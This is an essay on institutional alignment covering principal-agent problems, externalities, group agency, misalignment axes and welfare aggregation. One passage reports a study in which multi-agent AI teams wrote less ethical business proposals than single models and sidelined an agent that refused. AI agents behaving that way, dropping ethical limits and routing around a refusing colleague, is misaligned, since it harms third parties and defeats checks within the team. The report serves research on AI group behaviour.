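# What It Would Take to Align Institutions and Power Structures with Society's Interests

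## Delegation, institutions and the interests they are meant to serve

Institutional alignment is the degree to which an institution's conduct serves the interests of the people it affects, including when its own interests differ. A drug company that reports a side effect even though it will lose sales is well aligned in that respect, and so is a government that holds an election it expects to lose. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied parts of the subject, mostly as the principal-agent problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted the same vocabulary because they faced the similar problem of how to hand a task to something that acts on its own and still get the result they wanted.

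Here, an institution means an organisation that acts under lasting rules and roles. In a public hospital, for example, surgeons, nurses and managers come and go, but their posts remain, along with the duties of each post and the rules about who may do what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* similarly describes people filling a structure of interdependent roles, usually in a hierarchy. It adds that an informal culture develops alongside the written rules, so staff may stand by their colleagues whatever happens, even though no rule requires it. The economist Douglass North instead defined institutions as "the rules of the game", which *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* describes as the most widely cited definition. In North's sense, property law is an institution and the hospital is one of the players. The organisational sense suits questions about whose interests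 an institution serves, because an organisation has a budget, employs people and can answer for its decisions.

Most institutions work by delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has some freedom in how to carry it out. A family selling its house, for example, is a principal when it hires an estate agent, which it does because the estate agent knows the local market and has time to show buyers round. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent can use its better knowledge only if the principal leaves it some discretion, and that the same discretion lets a badly aligned agent do harm. The estate agent might, for instance, push for a quick sale at a low price to move on to the next commission.

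### What the principal cannot see

According to Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, delegation goes wrong when the agent both wants something different from the principal and has information that the principal lacks. If the principal could see everything, a contract could specify each action and penalise any departure from it, whatever the agent wanted. Economists distinguish three forms of this information problem, all of which arise when a city hires a contractor to rebuild a road.

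Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before anyone signs a contract. Suppose the road is worth £1.6 million to the city and will cost the contractor either £1.0 million or £1.4 million to build, with even odds, and only the contractor knows which. As in Laffont and Martimort's starting case, the city makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a single firm. An offer of £1.4 million always gets the road built and leaves the city £0.2 million better off. An offer of £1.0 million succeeds only half the time but then leaves the city £0.6 million better off, for an average gain of £0.3 million. A city that wants the larger average gain therefore offers £1.0 million. Half the time it gets no road, even though the road is worth more than it would cost to build and nobody has lied or shirked. Competing bids would shrink this loss, but Laffont and Martimort find that, in general, private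 information keeps society from making the best use of its resources.

Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises once work starts. The contractor can lay a thinner bed of gravel under the asphalt, and on opening day the road will look the same. When it cracks four winters later, the contractor can blame frost and heavy lorries. The city might hold back part of the fee until the road has lasted five years, but then the contractor carries the risk of bad weather and will charge for it.

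The third problem is conduct that nobody can prove to an outsider, which economists call nonverifiability. Suppose the city's engineer watched the contractor's crew lay asphalt in the rain but took no samples. The city and the contractor both know what happened, but a judge cannot establish it a year later. The penalty clause is then worthless, because a court has to enforce it.

Shared goals do not remove information problems. A contractor who sincerely wants to build the best possible road may choose the wrong surface because nobody mentioned the planned bus lane. For this reason, LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Laffont and Martimort would instead classify the bus lane case as a problem of coordinating a team whose members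 want the same thing. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it has practical implications, since a bonus that may cure shirking does not help a contractor who never heard about the bus lane. Laffont and Martimort also concede that cultural norms shape conduct alongside private incentives. Many contractors lay the full depth of gravel even when nobody is looking.

The city is an agent as well. Residents delegate to a council, the council to a roads department, and the department to a contractor, and the same three problems can arise at every link. Residents can rarely tell whether the council picked the contractor for its price or its connections. Most institutions are likewise agents to some people and principals to others. A council may supervise its contractors closely and still serve its residents badly.

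### Costs that fall on outsiders

Even flawless delegation can do harm. The contractor might build exactly the road the city ordered, with drains that empty onto a farm beyond the city boundary. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Pollution is the everyday example. Helbling explains in *Externalities* that a factory owner weighs the costs and profits of production but leaves out the indirect costs to others, such as a homeowner near the smokestack. The private cost of the goods is then lower than their full cost to society, so the factory makes too many of them. Externalities can also be benefits. When a firm pays for research, other firms can use the resulting knowledge for free, so firms left to themselves do too little research.

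Economists have proposed two main remedies. In 1920, Arthur Pigou suggested that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that the parties could often settle the matter by bargaining. Depending on who holds the right, the homeowner could pay the factory to emit less, or the factory could pay the homeowner to accept the pollution. Coase's remedy needs clear property rights, cheap negotiation and parties who don't hide important information from each other, so the information problems arise here too. Helbling notes that a bargain is unlikely to work if nobody can verify that the polluter took the precautions it promised.

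According to Korinek and Balwit, an institution that serves society's interests must properly account for its effects on others, so that the balance of good and harm is one that society would choose. It can still cause some externalities. A new road, for example, may be worth some noise.

### Direct and social alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Korinek and Balwit treat it as another case of delegation, with the system as agent and its operator as principal. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though in practice these may be separate parties. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions, and any of these steps can fail. A developer has more say over an agent's goals than an employer, who has to take employees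 with the goals they already have and steer them with pay and promotion. Korinek and Balwit see this as a difference of degree, since parents and military commanders also try to shape what other people want, and programmers are also limited in what they can build.

LaCroix matches each of the information problems to a known difficulty in AI. Developers cannot fully interpret how a large model works before deploying it (hidden information). They cannot observe everything that happens as it learns and operates (hidden action). As systems take on more complex work, people find it harder to check whether the results meet the original aim (nonverifiability).

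Writers on alignment often say that AI should do what "we" want, or share "our" values, without specifying who "we" are. Korinek and Balwit criticized this in 2022 and proposed two terms. **Direct alignment** means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else. **Social alignment** means that it pursues goals consistent with the interests of everyone it affects, including through externalities. Social alignment is harder to define because the people affected will disagree, and someone has to decide how to combine their interests. LaCroix adds that a system is only ever aligned relative to some principal, and only to a degree, so the same system can serve its developer well and its users badly.

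Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. In one, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out the applicants' race because he wants unbiased decisions. The program picks up race indirectly from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. Direct alignment fails because Ted does not get what he wanted. In the other, Mark runs a social network and builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged. The model succeeds, but it also makes users far more politically polarised. Mark learns of this and changes nothing. Direct alignment holds because the model does what its operator wants, but social alignment fails because of the polarisation.

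Korinek and Balwit then change one detail, so that Mark is dismayed to learn about the polarisation. The model and its effects on users are the same, but now direct alignment has failed too, because Mark gave the model a narrower goal than his own. An engineer who examined only the software could not tell the two cases apart, because they differ in what Mark wants and what he does once he knows about the polarisation.

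Mark's polarised users are better treated as an assumption than as a finding. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, perhaps because users kept following the accounts it had led them to. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run in collaboration with their owner, Meta, also found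 no effect on polarisation.

A larger experiment found a small one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives designed, for example, to favour posts that appeal across party lines. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which is roughly how much it has grown every two and a half years, on average, in recent decades. Active time fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about a third of a minute on X. Stray and colleagues expect bigger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, since their participants' friends and favourite accounts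 carried on as before. That is plausible, but no experiment on scattered individuals can confirm it.

The distinction still holds. The algorithm on X raised engagement, as such feeds are meant to do, but it also shifted political opinions, which users had not asked it to do. Whether that counts as a harm is debatable. The second experiment suggests that a platform could use a ranking with somewhat better social effects without losing much of its users' time. If so, the choice of ranking depends heavily on what the operator cares about.

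### Why the operator's own aims matter

When an AI system does what its operator wants, the operator's aims affect everyone the system touches. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that even a system perfectly aligned with the organisation running it can lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. The paper also traces how a user's goals get distorted, even when nobody wishes the user harm. A user comes to a social network for meaningful connection, but the recommender system registers engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that corporations create, own and manage AI systems, which "will inherit their objectives".

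"Inherit" is too strong as a prediction, since an operator may fail to get its objectives into the system, as Ted did. But progress on direct alignment makes the operator's character matter more, because a system that follows its operator more faithfully is more likely to turn bad aims into bad results.

Law and custom already constrain operators, and through them the AI systems they use. A civilian may not kill someone, so a civilian may not program a robot to do it. Korinek and Balwit observe that this arrangement is enough only if the operator complies fully with social norms and the system does exactly what the operator intends. Where either condition fails, they favour rules that apply to the AI system directly, which can sometimes be easier to enforce than the old ones. For example, it is simpler to test a lending algorithm for bias than to test the private judgements of a hundred loan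 officers. Existing norms can also fail to cover what AI makes possible. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments could watch only a few high-value targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI removed that limit by reducing the labour needed, without any operator breaking a rule.

How much operators' aims matter depends on what AI systems can do and who runs them. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tests are unreliable beyond that point. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's *When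 AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that, by the company's own count, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Private businesses develop and control the leading systems, and the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many of the organisations that use AI are businesses too. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier.

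## What it means for an institution to be aligned

Calling an institution aligned with society may mean that it aims to serve society's interests, that it actually serves them, or that the people it affects can correct it when it fails to. A charity that means well but wastes its money is aligned in the first sense but poorly aligned in the second.

An institution can be aligned under one of these readings and not under another, as the following cases show. A profit-seeking bakery has four rivals on the same street. An independent central bank sets interest rates, and the government cannot dismiss its governor over an unwelcome decision. A dictator sincerely wants his people to thrive and governs well. An elected government persecutes a minority because most voters want it to. A pension fund pays its members well, partly from the profits of a coal-fired power station whose smoke drifts over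 a town where none of the members live.

| | Does it aim at society's interests? | Does its conduct serve them? | Can the people affected correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery with four rivals | No, it aims at profit | Mostly, where it bears its own costs | Customers can leave; neighbours need the law |
| Independent central bank | Yes, through its legal mandate | Yes, if its judgement is sound | Slowly, by changing the law |
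| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Persecuting government | It aims at what most voters want | No | The majority can; the minority cannot |
| Polluting pension fund | It aims at its members' interests | For members, but not for the town | Members can; the town cannot |

The bakery sells good bread at a fair price because its customers could otherwise go next door. Its success hurts the other four bakeries, but that alone does not make it misaligned. Korinek and Balwit point out that social norms let competitors take business from each other, as long as consumers benefit and everyone obeys the law. But competition does not prevent harm to people outside the sale. If the ovens fill the flats upstairs with smoke, a bakery that bought a filter would have to charge more than its rivals, so strong competition makes it less likely to buy one.

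Making an institution easier to correct is not always better, because people sometimes want protection from their own short-term wishes. Lawmakers deliberately kept voters from quickly overturning a central bank's decisions, since a government facing an election may be tempted to cut interest rates and leave the inflation for later. Correction is still possible. For instance, the member states could change the European Central Bank's mandate, which is set by treaty, if they all agreed. Slow correction does more harm where things change fast, and Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology moves much more quickly.

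Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that an AI system was misaligned. Otherwise, people could call any failure misalignment after the fact, and nobody could test the claim. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an act by what someone could have known at the time. The same standard suits institutions. If the central bank raises interest rates on the best forecasts available, and a recession follows after a large foreign bank collapses a month later, the recession is weak evidence that the central bank was misaligned. But if the pension fund's trustees have read ten years of asthma figures from the town and kept the power station running, they have put their members' returns ahead of the town's health.

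According to Korinek and Balwit, a perfect altruist who carried out society's preferences would in theory solve the social alignment problem. But if the altruist misjudged those preferences, or if they changed, the altruist would become a dictator. They consider this a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct the error.

Democracy does not protect the persecuted minority, though, because most voters are content with the government they could replace. Correction protects people only if those who are harmed can bring it about, for example through courts that can strike down a law. An institution may also influence the wishes by which people judge it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of good conduct. Großmann describes how AI systems could gradually change the values people use to evaluate them, and a government that runs the schools and the main broadcaster can do something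 similar.

The pension fund is aligned with its members but misaligned with the country as a whole. Korinek and Balwit allow for this by considering social alignment separately for a group, a country or humanity.

Institutional alignment is defined by conduct. Aims and correction also matter because a good record shows only past conduct. The right aims give an institution some guidance in situations that no rule covers, and people's ability to correct it gives it a way to recover from its mistakes.

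### Commitment, constraint and dependence

Whether an institution's good conduct will last depends on what sustains it, which can be commitment, constraint or dependence. Commitment means that the rules make serving people the job, and staff treat it that way even when nobody is watching. Constraint means that somebody else would stop or punish bad conduct. Dependence means that the institution needs something from the people it serves, such as their money, work or votes.

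The dictator's good government depends only on his commitment. It may end when he dies, or earlier if a failed coup frightens him. Organisations can sustain a commitment for longer than one person can, because they recruit and train successors and write their purpose into a charter. But commitment is hard to keep under pressure. If one baker pays for the smoke filter out of principle, the four rivals may drive that baker out of business, leaving only bakers without filters on the street even if nobody's values change.

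Constraints can keep working when an institution's leaders or their motives change. A law against smoke applies to the next owner of a power station as well as the present one. But the law fails if inspectors cannot see the smoke, or if the company gains influence over them. A constitution can protect a minority from a hostile government, but only while that government lacks the power to replace the judges. Constraints also cover only what the rule-makers foresaw. Edelman and colleagues suggest that, as AI advances, trading bots may follow the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit.

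Dependence works without goodwill or inspectors. The bakery needs customers, and competition lets them go elsewhere. Institutions also tend to be weak when they act against interests that all their people share, since the same people staff and fund them. However, dependence protects only the people the institution needs. The persecuting government needs the majority, and the pension fund needs its members, but neither needs the people it harms. Dependence can also disappear without anyone breaking a promise or a law. If the bakery buys out its four rivals, its customers have nowhere else to go. A state that strikes oil needs its taxpayers less, and AI that replaces human work could make both firms and governments less dependent on people.

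Good conduct in most institutions rests on a mixture of supports, which can be examined by taking one away and asking what is left. If a government appoints a crony as central bank governor, the legal mandate remains, and so do the other members of the committee that sets the rate. If parliament then repeals the mandate, the staff's professional habits may last a few more years. The subjects of a benevolent dictator have nothing left to protect them once his goodwill goes. The dictator and the bank may behave equally well now, but the bank's good conduct is much more likely to survive a shock.

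A good record is weak evidence of alignment when the institution had little to gain from behaving badly. If a bakery faces strong competition, cheating its customers would usually cost it money, so years of honest trading are little evidence of how it would behave as the only bakery in town. A firm that recalled a faulty product when it could have hidden the fault has provided better evidence, because it acted against its own interests.

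### Whether an institution has aims

When we talk about an institution's aims and commitment, we assume that it can have them. On Korinek and Balwit's practical view, an institution has aims whenever describing it that way helps people predict what it will do. A driver who sees someone walk straight towards a crossing assumes that the person wants to cross, because this predicts what comes next better than studying the movement of each leg. Similarly, it is often useful to describe a business as trying to earn profits, or a university as trying to advance research and education.

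A sceptic could still say that an institution's aims are only shorthand for its members' aims. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. If Quinton was right, aligning an institution would mainly mean finding members with good aims.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that this account is incomplete, because a group can be bound to a judgement that most of its members reject. His argument starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in how courts vote. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes compensation for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable only if his negligence caused the injury and he owed the victim a duty of care. The judges vote as follows.

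| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority finds that the defendant caused the harm, a majority finds that he had a duty of care, and a majority denies that he is liable, even though liability follows from the first two findings. The defendant is not liable if the court votes only on the conclusion, but he has to pay if it votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them.

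Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. With Christian List, Pettit proved more generally that when questions are logically linked in this way, no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction but leave many pressing questions undecided.

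The pattern is not necessarily rare. If each of three judges picked at random among the four possible pairs of answers to the premises, both premises would pass and the conclusion would fail in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9%. Real judges do not vote at random, so this figure is only an illustration.

In another of Pettit's examples, the three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each point still wins by two votes to one. If the chair takes a vote on each point and bases the decision on the results, the company adopts a measure that all its owners oppose.

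The dilemma also builds up over time. Pettit imagines a political party that votes against raising taxes in March and for more defence spending in June. In September a majority may also favour more spending elsewhere, even though each member has a consistent budget in mind. A party that adopted all three positions would be ridiculed, so it has to base some new decisions on past ones. Pettit concludes that a group that regularly does this forms judgements and intentions of its own. The group cannot exist without its members, but its views can differ sharply from theirs.

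Critics reply that the members are still in control, because they can vote strategically. Judge A, who thinks the defendant is not liable, can see that voting on the premises will lead to the opposite verdict. If A falsely votes "no" on whether the defendant caused the harm, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant is found not liable. The court's view then looks like its own judgement, but it is the result of A's strategic vote.

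*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also offers some evidence from real courts. It tests whether a court's stated premises carry as much weight in later cases when only a minority of its judges supported them as when a majority did. Equal weight would suggest that the court has a mind of its own. The test found no such discontinuity between the court and its judges, which favours sceptics of group agency. But a discontinuity may be unusually hard to find in courts, because where judges publish separate opinions, later courts can see how many of them supported each premise. Outsiders who deal with a company rarely know how its managers voted.

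Whether groups really have minds matters little for institutional alignment. The court example already shows that three honest people with fixed opinions can reach opposite verdicts under different procedures. An institution therefore needs both good people and procedures that reflect its commitment. A reformer who replaces the staff but keeps the procedures may get the same decisions as before.

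### Three axes of misalignment

LaCroix separates misalignment into three axes, which he calls objectives, information and principals. They help show where an institution or an AI system has gone wrong. He developed them for AI systems, but they carry over easily to institutions because he took the framework from the study of human organisations. His main example is predictive policing, in which software estimates where crime is likely so that police can decide where to patrol.

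The objectives axis concerns whether the goal a system pursues matches the goal people have in mind. For example, police want less crime, but the software that recommends where to patrol cannot observe future crime, so it learns from records of past arrests. Those records partly measure where the police have been. Districts with many patrols produce many arrests, so the software recommends sending them more patrols.

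The information axis concerns who can see and check what the system does. Residents cannot inspect the data or the model, and the police may not understand why the software marks one street as high-risk. Better records would not fully solve this. Großmann cites a 2018 analysis by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, which found that patrols can keep concentrating in the same area even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go, because they learn little about the places they don't visit.

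The principals axis is about whose goals count. The people who live under the heaviest patrols have the least say over the software. LaCroix distinguishes a system's shareholders (everyone involved in making, running, regulating or using it) from its stakeholders (everyone it affects). The two groups overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they are different people.

An institution can improve on one axis without improving on another. The pension fund may have a clear objective and publish complete accounts, but it will still fail the town because the town is not among its principals. A contractor who lays too little gravel under a road fails mainly on information, and a central bank that tracks a price index without house prices may fail on objectives. Sometimes fixing a problem on one axis makes another worse. If the fund starts to count the town's health, it must weigh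 asthma against pensions, and its objective becomes much harder to state. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it, instead of simply whether the system is aligned.

### From AI system to firm to society

A well-aligned AI system in a well-aligned firm isn't necessarily good for society. Suppose an AI system runs the power station exactly as the operating company wants, the company does what the pension fund wants, and the fund does what its members want. The town's residents still breathe the smoke, because none of these parties acts on their behalf.

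A group can also be misaligned when its members behave well individually. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models working alone with teams built from the same model. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of these, the AI wrote a consulting proposal for a scenario based on a US federal enforcement action. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher margins. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending and later faced a $335 million settlement. In the consulting teams, agents took roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other.

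An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than a model working alone on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because the model working alone refused the task more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing who had produced them also found a gap.

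Judging by the transcripts, this seems to have happened partly because agents with a narrow piece of the work lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. Also, when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it, much as a manager might take a file away from an accountant who won't sign it. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to create such conflicts and do not claim that every model behaves this way. Anthropic has also released several models since Opus 4.1. But one realistic case is enough to refute the assumption that a team of aligned agents must itself be aligned.

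Großmann concludes that people have to establish alignment again at each level of organisation. A whole can also serve society better than its parts try to. The five bakers all want profit, and together they give the street cheap bread. In a trial, neither lawyer tries to give a balanced account, but the contest between them may help the court find the truth. Inspecting each part of an institution therefore can't replace looking at what the whole institution does.

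### Alignment with humanity

Society, or even humanity, is at the far end of the chain. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has objected that "humanity" is not the kind of thing one can be aligned with. Korinek and Balwit quote his definition, on which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition only works if the operator can want something. A person can, and perhaps so can a company with a settled way of making decisions, but humanity has no such way of deciding what it wants. Christiano also applies a demanding standard to individuals. He hopes that the world would be unusually happy to see someone like him in power, but he doubts that he is aligned with anyone except perhaps himself, in the sense that people want AI systems to be aligned with them.

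One reply accepts the objection for his strict sense of "alignment" but uses a looser one. In this looser sense, institutional alignment is a matter of degree and concerns the interests of many people, who need not share a single will. A water company can serve ten million customers well or badly even if they agree on very little, since each has an interest in avoiding cholera. LaCroix also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and finds it easiest to achieve for narrow goals that concern few people, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Alignment gets harder as a system does more things for more people.

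Korinek and Balwit offer another reply, based on partial agreement. Suppose nearly everyone in a city ranks clean water above both a new stadium and a new opera house, but people disagree about which building is better. The city then has a partial ranking of outcomes, but not the complete one that a social welfare function (a rule for ranking outcomes by how each member of society fares) would provide. A council that builds the stadium while the water is dirty acts against the partial ranking. Once the water is clean, the council can build either and remain socially aligned. Larger and more varied groups agree on less, so for humanity the ranking may cover little beyond matters such as saving lives.

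The partial ranking can fail to protect a persecuted minority. Complete agreement is so rare that Korinek and Balwit allow a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement. But if a minority makes up 2% of the population and everyone else wants to persecute it, persecution meets that standard. They describe rights as a common way to record what a society agrees on. A right can protect the 2% from the other 98%, but only if it holds even when nearly everyone opposes it, so its authority cannot come only from the number of people who agree with it.

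The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose seeking agreement on a fair process instead, and aligning AI with the principles it produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. LaCroix adds that a fair process can still produce a badly specified goal that nobody can check, and that people with more power or expertise will have more influence over the process in practice. A minority may also take part in the process and still lose every vote.

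## Whose interests count as society's, and how they can be combined

A council that wants to serve its town has to decide what counts as a benefit, whose benefits to count, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Reasonable people disagree on all of these, and the answers can change which policy comes out best.

### Preferences, interests and values

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee. An interest is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not the person wants it. Values are harder to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant to meet an old friend may check that it is open and that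 it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

Preferences, interests and values often favor the same choice, but addiction can make them conflict. A smoker who buys another packet after trying to quit four times shows a preference for cigarettes, but her interest is in healthy lungs, and she values being around for her grandchildren. Misinformation can have a similar effect. A man may drink from a well because he believes the water is clean, though he would stop if he knew it contained arsenic.

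Adaptation to poverty is harder to spot. A girl who grows up where no girl goes to school may sincerely say she doesn't want to go, because she has adjusted her hopes to what is available. A survey would record her as content. A government that served only stated preferences could then save money by keeping her expectations low.

But an institution that overrides people's preferences for their own good can excuse almost anything. One safeguard is to change the circumstances and leave the choice with the person. The government can put up a sign at the well, offer the smoker help with quitting, and open a free school for girls. Nobody is forced to enrol, and if girls do, their earlier answers were a poor guide to what they wanted.

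### Three ways to combine welfare

Suppose a country must choose one of four transport policies, and its population is divided equally between the city, the suburbs and the villages. Policy A is a motorway that helps the city and suburbs but cuts through the villages. Policy B is a bus network with the same service everywhere. Policy C is a new railway, and Policy D is the same railway built late and over budget. Suppose also that we can score how well each group would fare under each policy.

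| Policy | City | Suburbs | Villages | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: motorway | 9 | 6 | 1 | **16** | 54 | 1 |
| B: buses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |
| C: railway | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | **90** | 3 |
| D: late railway | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 40 | 2 |

A social welfare function reduces each row to one number. The utilitarian rule adds the scores, so it ranks the motorway first. In moving from C to A, the city gains 3 points, the suburbs gain 1 and the villages lose 2, for a net gain of 2. The villagers can object that somebody else's shorter journey does nothing for them. Utilitarians often reply that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so their rule already favours the poor. That reply depends on how they measure welfare. Korinek and Balwit point out that if each extra unit of consumption adds the same welfare for everyone, maximising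 the sum means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores, and the railway wins. The result depends on each group's proportional gain or loss, so the same change in score has more effect when the group has little to begin with. Moving from C to A raises the city's score by 50% and the suburbs' by 20%, but it cuts the villages' score by two-thirds, and the product falls from 90 to 54. In Nash's work on bargaining, the scores measure each party's gain over what it would have if they reached no agreement.

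The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks policies only by how the worst-off group fares. The buses rank first because they leave nobody below 4. Critics object that the rule gives no weight to everyone else. Even if the railway raised the city's score to 600, the buses would still rank first, because the villages score one point higher with them.

The result also depends on the scale. Suppose a statistician adds 10 to every score, which leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. The motorway still has the highest sum and the buses still have the highest minimum, but the motorway now also has the highest product (3,344, against 3,120 for the railway). Multiplying only the villages' scores by ten instead leaves the railway with the highest product, but the buses overtake the motorway on the sum. Welfare has no natural unit or zero point, so a seemingly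 technical choice of scale can decide which policy wins.

Korinek and Balwit add that welfare functions, as commonly used, depend only on outcomes. A society may also care whether the government heard the villagers before it took their land. An analyst could subtract points if the government did not hear them, but it is hard to say how many.

### Who is included

Now suppose the villages are across a national border, and the government counts only its own citizens. The motorway then wins under every rule, with a sum of 15, a product of 54 and a minimum of 6, and both remaining groups like it best. The three rules disagreed only because of the villagers. The choice of whose interests count can therefore matter more than the rule for combining them.

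Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment covers everyone a system affects, including foreigners. Governments answer mainly to their own citizens, and many people think governments are entitled to put those citizens first. A middle position distinguishes helping from harming, so that a government doesn't have to build a railway for foreign villagers but must not run a motorway through their homes without their agreement.

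Future people cannot vote, protest or bargain. Economists often discount future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 3%, a harm a century from now counts about one-nineteenth as much as the same harm today, while at 1% it counts more than a third as much. Policies also affect how many people will exist. Ten people with a welfare score of 2 have a higher total than four people with a score of 4, so a larger population can rank higher on the utilitarian sum even though its members are worse off. Using the average avoids this, but then the birth of a happy person counts as a loss if that person is slightly less happy than everyone else.

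Animals raise the problem of scale again. A hen has an interest in avoiding pain, but nobody knows how to compare her welfare with a person's. If a hen counts for a thousandth of a person, a farm with 100,000 hens matters as much as 100 people, but if she counts for a hundred-thousandth, it matters only as much as one. Neither hens nor future people can state a preference about farm policy, so somebody else has to judge their interests, and they cannot complain if that person judges badly.

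### What can be ruled out without a complete ranking

All three groups prefer the railway (C) to the late railway (D), but they disagree about the other five pairs among the four transport policies. The country therefore has only what Korinek and Balwit call a partial ordering, which requires no welfare function and no comparison of scores between groups. A government that builds D when it could have built C has failed everyone, but it can choose A, B or C without violating social alignment.

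Rights can rule out more options. If the country also agrees that no group may score below 2, only the buses and the railway remain, because the motorway fails that test. Korinek and Balwit give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law as real examples of rights that settle some questions and leave others open. People may agree to leave some open questions, such as how to design a new product, to individuals and firms. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit see resolving such conflicts as one of the basic goals of governance.

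Unanimous agreement is a good test for waste but gives little guidance on distribution. The villagers score 4 with the buses and 1 with the motorway, yet without the agreed minimum, the partial ordering does not rank either option above the other. A government could therefore favour the city in every such decision without violating the ordering.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Voting may not always settle what the partial ordering leaves open. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a library or a park, and three voters rank them as follows.

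| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Ben | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Cleo | Park | Clinic | Library |

A majority's preferences can go round in a circle, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three voters, Ann, Ben and Cleo, are choosing between a clinic, a library and a park for their town. Ann and Cleo prefer the clinic to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the park, and Ben and Cleo prefer the park to the clinic, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a chair who wants the park can get it by saving it until last.

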